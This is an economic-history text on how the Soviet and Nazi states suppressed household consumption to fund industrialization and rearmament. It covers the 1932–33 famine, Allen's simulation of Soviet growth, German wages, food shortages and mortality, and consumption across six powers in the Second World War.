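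The 92% figure is right only if no other cause of death was concentrated where Ukrainians lived. Such a cause is less likely because the pattern also appears among Ukrainians in Russia and across districts within provinces, is absent from the famine of 1892, and persists after accounting for kulak deportations and livestock losses. For similar harvests, the state took a share of grain 18 percentage points larger from a wholly Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. This difference accounts for an estimated 57% of excess deaths in Ukraine. The rest of the 92% is harder to trace to particular decisions, although the ban on migration probably explains some of it.

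Historians still dispute statistical work on this famine. Tauger argues in *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933* that Naumenko's earlier papers rely on invalid evidence.

### Bad harvests, bad plans or intent

Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, give more weight to two bad harvests and unachievable plans. The leadership expected a record harvest in 1931 and thought that tractors would replace horses within a few years. When grain ran short, it cut the collection plan for the 1932 harvest from 23.5 to 19.6 million tons and collected 18.5 million. It had planned to export 6.2 million tons from that harvest but exported only 1.8 million, down from 4.8 million the year before. Between February and July 1933, the Politburo, the party's leading committee, issued 35 secret decisions sending small amounts of food to the countryside.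 Townspeople were starving too, and by the summer urban death rates had at least doubled.

Davies and Wheatcroft argue that these retreats show the shortage was real and that Stalin did not set out to starve the peasants. They still hold him responsible for refusing to seek grain from abroad. According to figures from Markevich and colleagues, rural Ukraine was about 2.1 million tons short of its food needs after the collection. Stalin could have covered most of this shortfall by keeping that year's grain exports at home.

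Michael Ellman thinks some of the starvation was probably deliberate. In *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine*, he divides the causes of death into bad weather, policies with other aims, and policies meant to kill. He concedes that the intended deaths may have been a very small proportion of the total. His circumstantial evidence is that Stalin accused peasants of using starvation to wage war on the state, and that the government had already imprisoned, deported or resettled about three million of them.

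Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, uses the deportation plans for 1933 to argue against Davies and Wheatcroft. Leaders discussed deporting three million people, and the political police estimated that deporting two million would cost 1.4 billion roubles. As deaths from hunger rose, the government reduced the target to about half a million. Ellman suggests that starvation became a cheap substitute for deportation. Davies and Wheatcroft attribute the cut largely to regional officials who could not take in so many people. The timing does not settle the matter, since a government that dropped the plan because of its cost would have left much the same documents whether or not it welcomed the deaths.

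The two sides disagree about whether Stalin wanted peasants to die, but they agree that he cared more about industrialization than about peasants' lives. The point they agree on matters more for understanding how far a state will cut consumption.

### Whether agriculture paid for industry

The state collected more grain after 1928, but it also had to send goods back to the villages, above all tractors to replace horses that had died. The Soviet historian A. A. Barsov used archival data to measure both flows. He defined agriculture's surplus as its sales to industry minus its purchases from industry, at constant prices (Harrison 1977, *The Soviet Economy in the 1920s and 1930s*). By this measure, the surplus was no larger during the First Five-Year Plan than in 1928.

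Economists then disagreed about which prices to use. Millar (1979), in *Two Views on Soviet Collectivization of Agriculture*, prefers 1928 prices, at which resources flowed into agriculture on balance. Ellman argues that these prices undervalued farm goods relative to the labour that went into them. When he gives farm goods more weight, resources flow out of agriculture. An invented example shows how the same goods can produce both results:

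| | Before collectivization | After |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods sold to industry | 100 | 105 |
| Manufactures bought from industry | 100 | 115 |
| Net transfer to industry if all goods are worth 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Net transfer if farm goods are worth 1.5 | 50 | 42.5 |

After collectivization, agriculture was a burden on industry when measured in 1928 prices, but a source of funds when measured with Ellman's labour-based weights. The transfer from agriculture to industry shrank by both measures, and would have grown only if one unit of farm goods were worth more than three units of manufactures. Millar and Ellman agree that collectivization did not increase the net transfer. Neither measure is neutral, because 1928 prices already reflected the state's control over what it paid for grain and charged for manufactures, and Ellman's weights treat labour as the only input.

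Allen values farm sales at retail prices minus processing costs, which makes agriculture an important source of saving. If townspeople in the example pay 2 for each farm good and peasants receive 1, the 105 units are worth 210, and the net transfer after collectivization is 95. The extra 105 is turnover tax. Counting it as the peasants' contribution assumes that they would otherwise have received the money. If abolishing the tax would have made bread cheaper instead, town workers were paying it.

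Allen argues that peasants bore at least part of the tax. Demand from growing towns raised free-market food prices enough to shift the terms of trade in agriculture's favour, but the shift would have been larger without the tax. In his simulations, an investment boom lowers peasant incomes when farms are collectivized but not under the NEP. Yet he finds that collectivization added little to growth.

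Ellman thinks workers paid for most of the new investment, many of them peasants who had just moved to town. By his figures, saving rose from 14.8% of national income in 1928 to 44.1% in 1932, while inflation cut real wages. He credits collectivization with bringing the state more grain and more urban labour. Millar, who calls collectivization "a massive policy error", replies that better grain prices and higher urban wages could have done the same, and that the destruction of food supplies was itself a major cause of the inflation.

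Peasants lost a great deal even though the net transfer was no larger. Much of what they lost did not go to industry, because the animals died and the next harvest shrank. Suppressing consumption can therefore take far more from households than it adds to investment.

### The limit

Starvation did not bring down the government, which fed its most important workers first and had enough police to control the villages. But pushing consumption below subsistence lowered farm output. According to Markevich and colleagues, hungry peasants ate seed grain after the 1931 harvest, which reduced the next one. The state then collected less grain, earned less foreign currency and failed to build the reserves it wanted in case of war with Japan. It also cut bread rations in the towns, and textile workers in the Ivanovo region rioted in 1932.

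The leadership made some concessions that year, including lower quotas and the right to a family plot, but it also introduced the death penalty for stealing collective-farm property. Hunger had killed or weakened much of the workforce, but Ellman cites evidence that peasants in the North Caucasus worked harder in 1933 because they had learned that disobedience could mean starvation.

Markevich and colleagues find that grain production in heavily Ukrainian areas recovered by 1936, although the rural population had still not recovered in 1939. The government had sent these areas extra tractors, apparently to make up for the missing labour. Building those tractors took steel and engineering capacity that industry could have used elsewhere. At the start of 1939, the country had little more than half as many horses as in 1928.

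## Soviet living standards and the returns to heavy industry, 1928–1940

Townspeople also paid for the first five-year plans. The government taxed their bread and drove up prices by printing money to build factories. It then took over retail trade, fixed prices and rationed consumer goods.

### Rations and wages

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, describe a system of several retail price levels that lasted from 1929 to 1934. Townspeople with ration cards bought most of what they needed at the lowest prices, while peasants paid much higher "commercial" prices for manufactured goods. This gave villagers another reason to leave for the towns, and in 1933 the government introduced passports to slow the migration. By 1935 it had abolished rationing.

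When state shops run out of goods at official prices, shoppers queue or pay more at a farm market. Cheremukhin and colleagues write that official and farm-market prices had converged by 1937 and that there were no apparent shortages. But *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) reports that R. W. Davies and his co-authors found that unspent cash and farm-market prices both rose in the late 1930s, which suggests that goods in state shops were becoming scarcer. Both accounts can be right if shortages eased until 1937 and then returned as arms production grew.

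Retail prices rose roughly tenfold between 1928 and 1937, much faster than wages. The economist Janet Chapman found in the 1950s and 1960s that real industrial wages had fallen, and most later researchers agree. *Russian Real Wages Before and After 1917* (Allen and Khaustova, 2017) drew on her data to compare wages with the cost of keeping a family of four at subsistence. Its basket allows each person 267 kg of rye bread, 50 kg of potatoes and 5 kg of meat a year, and three square metres of housing. In 1937 a carpenter earned 40% more than the family's basket cost and a cotton worker 7% more. A building labourer earned three quarters of the cost, so he could not support a family alone.

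These real wages were about as low as those of 1880. The fall looks especially steep because 1928 was a good year for workers. Between 1913 and 1928, real wages rose by about 90% for Moscow building workers and more than doubled for cotton workers. Families could also make up for lower wages by sending more people out to work. If wages fell by a third, a family with two earners could keep its old income by sending one more member out to work, although it then had less time for everything else.

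### Consumption per head

Allen (1997), in *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development*, rebuilt the Soviet national accounts along the lines of Abram Bergson's pioneering study. The amounts are in billions of 1937 roubles, and the shares follow from them:

| | 1928 | 1932 | 1937 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 178.4 | 165.1 | 251.3 | 253.2 |
| Investment | 11.3 | 22.4 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
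| Military spending | 1.0 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 40.5 |
| Other government spending | 9.4 | 21.7 | 32.3 | 40.3 |
| GDP | 200.1 | 210.7 | 334.9 | 371.9 |
| Household consumption share | 89% | 78% | 75% | 68% |

Household consumption's share of national output fell by 14 percentage points between 1928 and 1937. The level of the share depends on the prices used. Shop prices in 1937 included the turnover tax, which makes consumer goods count for more in these accounts. Removing the tax would lower the share in both years, but by more in 1937, so the measured fall would be larger.

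Economists disagree about whether Soviet consumption per head rose or fell in the 1930s. Bergson found that it fell slightly, and he and Chapman thought that it did not regain its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. In *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928–1940*, Allen finds a rise of 27% between 1928 and 1937. Holland Hunter and Janusz Szyrmer's 1992 figures imply a rise of about a quarter by the late 1930s.

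Part of the disagreement comes from how real consumption is measured. One method divides household spending by a price index. Suppose spending per head rose tenfold. If prices also rose tenfold, consumption did not change, but if they rose only eightfold, it grew by 25%. A modest error in the price index could account for the whole dispute, and such errors are likely when shops charge different customers different prices. Allen, like Hunter and Szyrmer, instead added up the quantities of goods that farms and factories produced. This avoids the price index but can miss a fall in quality, because a pair of boots that soon falls apart counts the same as a good pair.

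The measured increase in consumption also depends on the years compared. In Allen's accounts, total household consumption was below its 1928 level from 1931 to 1933. In 1936 it was 13% above that level, but population growth had absorbed most of the gain. In 1937 it was 41% above, mainly because the food that peasants kept for themselves had nearly doubled. Total consumption was still more than a third above the 1928 level in 1938 and 1939, so the increase does not depend on 1937 alone. But for most of the period between 1928 and 1937, the average person consumed little more than in 1928, and less in the worst years.

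### How wages could fall while consumption rose

Allen accepts that real wages fell in most urban occupations. He reconciles this with rising consumption by pointing to the millions of people who moved to the towns, where people consumed much more than villagers had in 1928. An invented example shows how this affects the average:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 80 people consuming 100 each | 60 people consuming 100 each |
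| Townspeople | 20 people consuming 200 each | 40 people consuming 180 each |
| Average consumption | 120 | 132 |

Average consumption rises by 10%, but the whole increase goes to the 20 people who moved to town. Those who already lived there lose 10%, and those who stay in the village gain nothing. Allen also finds smaller gains for some established townspeople, including those who moved into better-paid jobs and the growing number who worked in administration, health and education.

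It is hard to say how much better off the migrants were. They ate and bought more than they had in the village, but some had left because the government had taken their farms or grain. Food and housing also cost more in towns, so some of their spending went on things they used to produce themselves.

### The calorie estimates

Allen's estimates of the food available per person each day also show a rise:

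| Period | Calories per person per day |
|---|---|
| 1895–1910 | 2,100 |
| Late 1920s | 2,500 |
| 1932 | 2,022 |
| Late 1930s | 2,900 |
| 1970 | 3,400 |

Allen's figure for 1929 is only 2,030, almost the same as for 1932, although there was no famine in 1929. He concludes that the famine resulted from how the state distributed food, not from an absolute shortage. But a fall of almost a fifth from the late-1920s average without a famine also raises doubts about the annual figures.

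The estimates of food consumption start from farm output and subtract what people did not eat, such as seed and animal feed. A small percentage error in output can therefore become a larger percentage error in food. If farms harvest 100 units and use 40 for other purposes, 60 are left to eat. If the true harvest was 90, only 50 are left, so 10% less output means 17% less food.

Davies and his co-authors criticize Allen's estimates of how much food peasants kept for themselves, and rely on Soviet surveys of what households ate. Stephen Wheatcroft, also using such surveys, found that calorie consumption fell somewhat over the interwar decades. Sergei Nefedov found that the farm population consumed 20% fewer calories in 1937 than in the mid-1920s. Allen's accounts show peasants keeping slightly more food in 1937 than in 1928, even though there were fewer of them. Migration cannot explain the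 difference between Nefedov's and Allen's estimates, because both cover people who were still farming.

Surveys are only as reliable as the choice of families and the honesty of their answers. Allen cites estimates that life expectancy rose by three years for men and five for women during the 1930s, which gives his view some support. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that Wheatcroft's data also show falling death rates outside the famine years and a small increase in height. But better medical care can lower death rates even if people eat no more, and the accounts count state clinics as government spending. The evidence for better health is therefore stronger than the evidence for better diets, particularly in the villages.

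### Allen's simulation of heavy industry

To find out which policies produced the growth, Allen built a model of about fifty equations based on Feldman's. It includes agriculture, services, migration and the markets for food and consumer goods. He then changed three policies in the model and calculated what GDP would have been in 1939.

The first policy is the share (g in Feldman's equations) of new producer goods that the state puts back into producer-goods industries. Allen compares 7%, the share in the 1920s, with 23%, which he considers typical of the mid-1930s.

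A private firm hires until another worker would add less to output than his wage. Soviet firms had output targets, and they could hire beyond that point because they expected the state to cover their losses, which the economist János Kornai later called a soft budget constraint. Suppose a worker costs 3,000 roubles a year and adds 1,000 roubles of output. The firm loses 2,000 roubles, but national output rises by 1,000 if he would have added nothing had he stayed on a farm. If he would have added 1,500 there, national output falls by 500.

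The third is whether the government collectivizes agriculture or continues the NEP. The results, in billions of 1937 roubles, are:

| Share reinvested in producer goods | Hard budgets | NEP with soft budgets | Collectivization with soft budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 240.6 | 284.8 | 270.1 |
| 12% | 252.8 | 303.6 | 293.5 |
| 17% | 268.6 | 324.0 | 321.6 |
| 23% | 290.3 | 348.3 | 364.6 |

Actual GDP in this version of the accounts rose from 200.9 in 1928 to 344.9 in 1939. With the investment pattern of the 1920s and hard budgets, it would have reached only 240.6 in 1939, which Allen says amounts to no growth per person. Giving priority to heavy industry raises the 1939 figure by 21%, to 290.3. Adding soft budgets raises it another 20%, to 348.3, and adding collectivization another 5%, to 364.6. Allen concludes that soft budgets and investment in heavy industry are enough to explain Soviet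 growth.

Even the last 5% is doubtful. In the model, collectivization raises GDP only when the state reinvests 23% in producer goods, and reduces it at the three lower rates. Allen himself calculated an average rate of 16% for 1929–34 in a 1997 paper. With all three Soviet policies included, the model also overestimates actual GDP by almost 20 billion roubles, more than the 16 billion it attributes to collectivization.

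### What Allen fixes in advance

Allen sets how the model divides investment, rather than having planners choose. He also takes farm output, military spending and most government services from historical data or his own assumptions. Migration depends on how much more people consume off the farm than on it, a relationship Allen fitted roughly by eye to 1930s data.

He had to make more assumptions for the NEP scenario. He assumes there would have been no famine, and that net farm output would have been 51% higher in 1933 and 16% higher in 1939 than under collectivization. Fewer peasants would have moved to the towns because village life would have been better. He also assumes the government would have supplied tractors as vigorously as it actually did, and says he modelled the NEP in the most "progrowth" way possible. Assumptions less favourable to the NEP would make collectivization look more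 useful.

Another assumption that favours the Soviet investment drive is that farms had many more workers than they needed. As evidence, Allen cites grain yields in European Russia, which were similar to those in comparable parts of North America, where the average farm was eight times as large. Soft budgets contribute so much to growth in the simulation because factories take on people the farms can spare.

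The other assumption is that total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain, rises with the capital stock. Allen estimated that productivity rose by about 2% a year, and in his model every new factory makes the whole economy more efficient. This is plausible if new plants bring better technology, but the model then cannot show whether building too fast made factories less efficient.

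### A rival model

*Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) compares the Soviet economy with a projection of the tsarist one. In a market without barriers, workers would leave agriculture until one more worker added as much value on a farm as in a factory. If an extra factory worker adds far more, something is keeping people on the farms or keeping factories from hiring them. The model expresses such gaps, called wedges, as if they were taxes. Cheremukhin and colleagues measured the wedges for labour and capital in 1885–1913 and 1928–40, then calculated how Russia would have developed if the wedges and the rate of productivity growth had stayed as they were under the tsars.

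On this comparison, households in 1928–40 were as badly off under Stalin as they would have been on the tsarist path with 24% less to consume. But 14 percentage points of this loss arise because the country had less capital in 1928 than the tsarist trend implied, a shortfall caused by war, revolution and civil war before the first five-year plan began. The policies of 1928–40 account for the remaining 10 points or so, mainly because productivity fell.

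The generation born in 1940 gains 16.5% over its lifetime, because it inherits an economy in which capital and labour move more easily into industry. This gain is a projection that leaves out the Second World War and depends on how fast productivity grows after 1940. An imaginary consumer who lives forever from 1928 has a net loss of 1%, but many of the people who bore the early loss did not live to share the later gain. The calculation also uses a single average consumer, so it does not show that peasants suffered most from the famine, and it leaves out political repression. Cheremukhin and colleagues therefore regard their estimate of the loss as a lower bound.

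In the version they published in 2017, Cheremukhin and colleagues attribute tsarist Russia's slow industrialization mainly to monopolies and to barriers that kept new firms out of industry. Sergei Guriev, one of the four economists who built the model, says in Broadstreet's interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* that the Soviet economy "only slightly outperformed the Tsarist trend". The model implies that without the monopolies and entry barriers, tsarist GDP per head would have been about 50% above the actual Soviet figure by 1940.

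### Why the models disagree

In both models, much of Soviet growth comes from moving labour and capital from farms to factories. Their explanations for why factories took on so many people also partly overlap. In Allen's model, soft budgets let firms hire workers whom a private firm would turn away. In the rival model, output targets overcome monopolies' tendency to produce less and hire fewer workers.

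Allen differs most from Cheremukhin and colleagues on productivity. In 1928, agriculture employed 87% of workers but produced only 48% of GDP. If workers leaving agriculture had immediately produced as much as the average worker outside it, moving 20% of the workforce would have raised GDP by 69%. Cheremukhin and colleagues find that productivity outside agriculture instead fell by a third between 1928 and 1933 and was still well below its old trend in 1940. They point to inexperienced workers, purges of engineers, and the resources that went into tractors to replace horses that had died. Allen's equations rule out most of this fall because they tie productivity to the growing capital stock.

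The studies also use different baselines. Cheremukhin and colleagues extend the tsarist growth trend through the 1930s. Allen doubts that this growth would have continued, since it relied heavily on rising wheat prices, which collapsed between the wars. Zhuravskaya and colleagues, including Guriev, cite a study by Ivan Korolev that projects Russian growth from the performance of other countries. Most of its estimates for the 1930s fall below the level the Soviet Union reached, although they vary with the method. This supports Allen's baseline but does not address the criticism of how he treats productivity.

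Collectivization brings little benefit in either model. Allen finds that it reduced consumption per head even where it slightly raised GDP. In the rival working paper, continuing the NEP produces a path comparable to Stalin's if productivity grows at the tsarist rate, and a 20% gain in welfare if it grows as fast as in Japan.

### Which claims of suppression hold

Consumption grew more slowly than output in the 1930s. Even on Allen's figures, total consumption rose by 41% between 1928 and 1937, while GDP rose by 67%. Consumption per head fell in the early 1930s. Whether it was still lower at the end of the decade is disputed for the country as a whole, but a fall is more plausible for peasants who stayed in their villages.

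Whether households consumed less than they would have under another feasible policy depends on the alternative. Allen estimates that they consumed less than they would have with heavy investment under the NEP. But by 1939 they may have been better off than they would have been with the investment pattern and hard budgets of his slowest simulation.

Feldman had expected a larger machine industry to raise consumption eventually. In Allen's accounts, annual GDP rose by 37 billion roubles between 1937 and 1940, but military spending accounted for almost 26 billion of the increase and household consumption for less than 2 billion.

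## Rearmament and consumption in Nazi Germany, 1933–1939

Most German factories stayed in private hands, unlike those directed by the Soviet state, but the Nazi government that took power in January 1933 steered them by controlling wages, credit, imports and materials. Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s*, treats ownership and planning as separate questions, so in his account an economy can combine private ownership with a good deal of central direction.

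### Recovery from the slump

Germany began with millions of idle workers, so for a few years it could make more weapons without making fewer consumer goods. *Guns and Butter* (Spoerer and Streb, 2013) puts unemployment in the winter of 1932–33 at 7.6 million, close to a quarter of the labour force. Germany reached full employment by 1936.

Researchers disagree about how much of the recovery the government caused. Spree (2004), in *About the Relative Efficiency of the Nazi Work Creation Programs*, dates the turning point to the summer of 1932, before Hitler took office. Ritschl (2002), in *Deficit spending in the Nazi recovery, 1933–1938*, used statistical forecasts of output and found that deficits explain little of the recovery's speed. Fremdling and Staeglin (2016), in *The impact of work creation, rearmament, public and private investment on production*, counted the jobs that state orders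 created at contractors, at their suppliers and through workers' spending. They found three to four million such jobs in 1934 and 1935, and at least five million from arms production alone after that. But some of these people would have found other work without the state orders.

Fremdling and Staeglin's model shows why the government wanted to restrain consumer spending. In 1934 the government spent about 2.5 billion reichsmarks on work creation. If workers had spent their new wages as they normally did, farming would have gained a quarter to a third of the resulting jobs. Fremdling and Staeglin consider the increase in farm output this implies inconceivable, so food prices would have risen.

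### How the government steered private firms

The government abolished the trade unions in May 1933 and let officials called Trustees of Labour set pay. The trustees held basic wage rates near their depression level even when workers became scarce. Taxes also stayed at their high depression levels, as Ritschl notes in a passage quoted in *Hitler Was Not a Good Economist*.

The government paid arms makers through a shell company, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft, or Mefo, to keep the debt out of its budget. A firm that delivered guns drew a bill on Mefo, which had almost no capital, and Mefo promised to pay. The firm could sell this Mefo bill to a bank for cash because the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, stood ready to buy it. Holders could renew the bills for up to five years. By spring 1938, about 12 billion marks' worth were outstanding. Arms workers received their wages at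 once but made nothing households could buy, the problem Shanin had seen with Soviet girder factories.

Imports were the next constraint. Germany had defaulted on its foreign debts in stages between 1931 and 1933 (Ritschl 2012, *Reparations, Deficits, and Debt Default*) and could no longer borrow much abroad. Under the New Plan of September 1934, importers needed a foreign-currency permit before ordering goods, so officials could favour iron ore over meat or cotton. The currency Germany spent on Swedish iron could have bought Danish cattle (Baten and Wagner 2002, *Autarchy, Market Disintegration, and Health*).

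A law of December 1934 limited most cash dividends to 6% of a company's share capital. Companies had to put anything they distributed above that into public bonds on the shareholders' behalf, which gave managers a reason to reinvest profits. In November 1936 the government banned price increases without official permission. The ban protected the purchasing power of wages and held down the price of arms, but it also caused scarce goods to run out.

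In 1936 Hitler demanded that the army and the economy be ready for war within four years. He put Hermann Göring in charge of the Four-Year Plan, which expanded the production of synthetic fuel and rubber and the mining of low-grade domestic ore. From 1937 the government allocated steel by quota, so a firm with customers for sewing machines and money to expand could not make them without a quota.

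### Who chose what to produce, and what owners gained

In *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue that industrial firms still had ample freedom to choose their own production and investment. They write that even for war-related projects, the state usually offered firms a choice of contracts instead of using force. In *Corporate Freedom of Action*, Hayes calls such claims half-truths and argues that stressing the lack of a central plan diverts attention from a spiral of intervention.

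Both views can be right about a given contract. A manufacturer could refuse to make aircraft parts, but the state had already decided which other products would have materials and a market. The state could also build its own plants. When private steelmakers were unwilling to use low-grade domestic ore, the government founded a state steelworks at Salzgitter in 1937. Fremdling and Staeglin find that public and private investment were about equal before 1933, but by 1938 public investment was 11.7 billion marks and private investment was 7.5 billion.

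Owners who cooperated gained secure orders and a workforce that could not strike, and their firms grew. Labour's share of national income was lower than in 1929, according to Baten and Wagner, even though unemployment had fallen sharply. But the regime forced Jewish owners to sell their firms cheaply or seized the firms outright.

### Output, arms and household spending

A table in *Populo Spring 2019* (2019) gives gross national product (GNP, which is GDP plus net income from abroad) and military spending in billions of marks. The shares follow from the amounts:

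| | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 59 | 67 | 74 | 83 | 93 | 105 | 130 |
| Military spending | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 17.2 | 30.0 |
| Military share | 3% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 23% |

Britain spent 8% in 1938. The early German figures are especially uncertain because the government hid its military spending, as Nathan (1944) explains in *Germany's Expenditure for War*. Chambon cites an estimate that the military share rose 22-fold between 1933 and 1938, whereas it rises about fivefold in the table. The dispute is mostly about how low the share was in 1933.

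Baten and Wagner report that real GDP grew by about 55% between 1933 and 1937, but household consumption by only 19%. The population grew by about 3%, so consumption per head rose by roughly 15%. At constant prices, household consumption's share of GDP fell by nearly a quarter; a share of 80%, for example, would have fallen to 61%. Some of this fall was not due to suppression, because firms in 1933 were investing too little even to replace worn-out equipment, and investment would have taken a larger share of output in any recovery. But a normal recovery would not have put over a tenth of output into the military, as Germany did.

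Weekly pay rose mainly because people worked longer. The average working week was 3.6 hours longer by 1938 than in 1933, an increase that would raise pay for a 43-hour week by 8% at the same hourly rate. Official figures show real industrial wages back at their 1929 level by 1938, but they rely on a price index that understates inflation. Baten and Wagner think real weekly take-home pay in industry most likely never regained its 1929 level before the war. Families could still have more to spend than in 1929, because more of their members had jobs.

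### The fat shortage and the people's products

Germany imported much of its fat and animal feed, so the currency shortage soon affected food supplies. In 1935 and 1936, butter, lard and meat ran short in many towns, and Germans spoke of a *Fettlücke*, or fat gap. Price ceilings made the shortages worse, since farmers could earn more by selling butter illegally than by delivering milk to the dairy. In November 1936, police at one Bavarian village station confiscated 193 pounds of butter from four women traders.

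At first the leadership gave way on imports. In late 1935 Göring, whom Hitler had asked to settle a quarrel between the ministries, released foreign currency for fats. But the government mostly tried to change what people ate. Propaganda promoted rye bread, potatoes, fish and jam, which the country could largely supply itself. Officials made margarine producers mix in butter to save imported oil, and a new whaling fleet went out to supply fat. Spoerer and Streb point out that most households wanted margarine for everyday use, since butter cost more than twice as much. By 1937–38 Germans ate 22% more butter per head than ten years earlier, but 15% less margarine.

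The regime also offered "people's products". The cheap people's radio reached millions of homes and also carried propaganda. From August 1938 the Nazi leisure organisation Kraft durch Freude sold savings stamps towards a Volkswagen priced at 990 marks. A buyer saving the minimum of 5 marks a week needed almost four years to pay for the car, and the factory switched to war production before delivering any cars to the savers.

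The historian Hartmut Berghoff calls such promises "virtual consumption". Spoerer and Streb suggest that these promises may help explain why household saving rose from 5.4% of disposable income in 1937 to 8.2% in 1938. The Volkswagen scheme can account for very little of the increase. Even if 300,000 people had paid 5 marks a week for the last twenty weeks of 1938, they would have saved only 30 million marks, while total saving rose by well over a billion. Until 1938 Germans had saved less of their income than in the late 1920s, despite constant appeals to save more, so the government relied on controls to limit their spending on scarce goods.

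### Guns and butter

Burton Klein, an economist who had worked on the American bombing survey of Germany, argued in 1958 that the country's prewar rearmament had been smaller than people assumed and that civilian consumption had reached or passed its previous peak by 1937. He believed that once the economy was near full employment, the government was unwilling to cut consumption to produce more arms.

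Richard Overy replied that Hitler was preparing for a long, large war and had been holding back consumption to build the industrial base for it. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), likewise argues that rearmament was at the centre of Nazi economic policy from the start, and stresses how little was left for households. The figures for the last prewar years support Overy and Tooze. Baten and Wagner estimate that real arms spending rose by more than half in 1938 alone, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the government was unwilling to divert resources from consumers.

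How much living standards improved depends heavily on the starting year. Werner Abelshauser, who sums up Nazi policy as "as much butter as necessary, as many guns as possible", compares the late 1930s with 1932 and sees a clear improvement. Christoph Buchheim compares them with the late 1920s and sees much less improvement. Neither baseline is normal, since 1932 was the bottom of the slump and foreign loans had paid for much of the earlier boom.

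Spoerer and Streb tried to work out which diet Germans preferred. In 1927–28 a typical worker's family bought food worth 863 marks a year. The average diet of 1935–36 would have cost 859 marks at the same prices. The family could have afforded the later diet but chose more white bread, beef and fruit, so it presumably preferred its own. The test cannot rank the diet of 1937–38, because at 884 marks it would have exceeded the family's budget. It also assumes that tastes did not change.

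Winkler (2015), in *Feast or Famine*, estimated how severe the food shortages were from the budgets of 4,376 households surveyed in 1927 and 1937. He used the 1927 data to estimate how purchases depended on prices, income and family size, then predicted what the 1937 households would have bought at 1937 prices. Almost all of them bought less beef, white bread, cereals and fruit than predicted. He then calculated the price of each food at which households would have chosen the amount they actually got. Suppose a family wants 2 kg of beef at the official price but finds only 1 kg in the shops. If it would have chosen to buy only 1 kg at double the price, the effective price of beef is twice the official one.

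With these higher prices, food in 1937 is 11% more expensive, and the loss to a household with average characteristics is 137 marks, or 6.7% of its disposable income. When Winkler calculates the loss for each household separately, the average is only 74 marks. He also finds that food was cheaper in 1937 than in 1927. For an urban worker's household, the lower prices would have been worth 284 marks, and the shortages offset just over half of that. The surveys cannot show whether such workers were better off overall, because those in the 1927 sample were more skilled and earned more.

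### Deaths and children's heights

Baten and Wagner avoid prices altogether and look at health. Deaths per 10,000 people were:

| | 1928 | 1929 | 1932 | 1935 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 116 | 126 | 108 | 118 | 117 |
| England and Wales | 117 | 134 | 120 | 117 | 124 |
| Netherlands | 96 | 107 | 90 | 87 | 88 |

German mortality rose after 1932 while the European average fell. English death rates also rose, but the population there was ageing, and mortality fell in most age groups. In Germany the death rate among children aged 5 to 15 rose by 14%, although infant mortality fell by 19%. The average height of schoolchildren in Stuttgart and Leipzig, which had increased greatly during the 1920s, levelled off or fell.

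Baten and Wagner attribute the rise in mortality to a lack of protein, caused by import limits and price controls. Mortality rose most in large cities and in regions that had relied on imported food. Across 66 districts, each 1% fall in the beef an unskilled wage could buy was associated with a mortality increase about half a percentage point larger. The comparison covers only two years, 1932 and 1936, so an epidemic that hit the northwest hardest could produce a similar pattern. Diphtheria, the largest killer of children between one and fifteen, also spread while German authorities were slow to vaccinate. The evidence that children's health worsened is stronger than the evidence that diet was the main reason.

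Winkler finds body measurements unconvincing here because the two regimes were so close in time that a child of eight in 1936 had also lived through the slump. Baten and Wagner had already argued that the effects of the slump should have faded by the mid-1930s, since children in Leipzig recovered quickly after the hunger of 1947. Winkler adds that people liked the diet of 1937 less, but that it was not necessarily less nutritious.

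### The memory of 1918

Nazi leaders believed that hunger had helped cause the revolution of November 1918. *Hunger games* (Cox 2015) describes how the Allied blockade kept out food and fertilizer during the First World War. Hitler feared that discontent in the industrial cities could disrupt arms production, so the government kept bread and milk cheap and bought more grain from southeastern Europe even as it cut imports of meat and live cattle.

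The same memory was a reason to make the country less dependent on imported food, since an enemy could blockade it again. So the government protected the supply of bread but let the rest of the diet get worse. It did not ration consumer goods generally until late August 1939, a few days before it invaded Poland. During the war, it fed Germans partly by taking food from the countries it occupied.

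## Household consumption and war finance, 1939–1945

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) compares the share of national income that six great powers spent on the war. By 1943 the share was above two fifths in all of them except Italy. The table gives the peak share for the other five, with GDP per head in 1990 dollars.

| | GDP per head, 1938 | Peak military share of national income | GDP in that year compared with 1938 | Household consumption per head |
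|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6,134 | 45% (1944) | +87% | up about 16%, 1939–44 |
| United Kingdom | $5,983 | 55% (1943) | +27% | down about 15%, 1938–43 |
| Germany | $5,126 | 70% (1943) | +21% | down about 25%, 1938–43 |
| Japan | $2,356 | 76% (1944) | +12% | down about 15%, 1940–44 (total, not per head) |
| Soviet Union | $2,150 | 61% (1943) | −15% | down about 40% per worker, 1940–43 |

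The consumption figures are the weakest part of the table. The Soviet figure is a rough estimate from Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*. The British and German figures are Richard Overy's. The American and Japanese figures come from an index that Jerome Cohen published in 1949, as reproduced in Citizendium's *World War II, Homefront*. Cohen's index apparently covers total rather than per-person spending, and the American total rose by 23% while the population grew by about 6%. Economists still dispute whether American consumption really rose.

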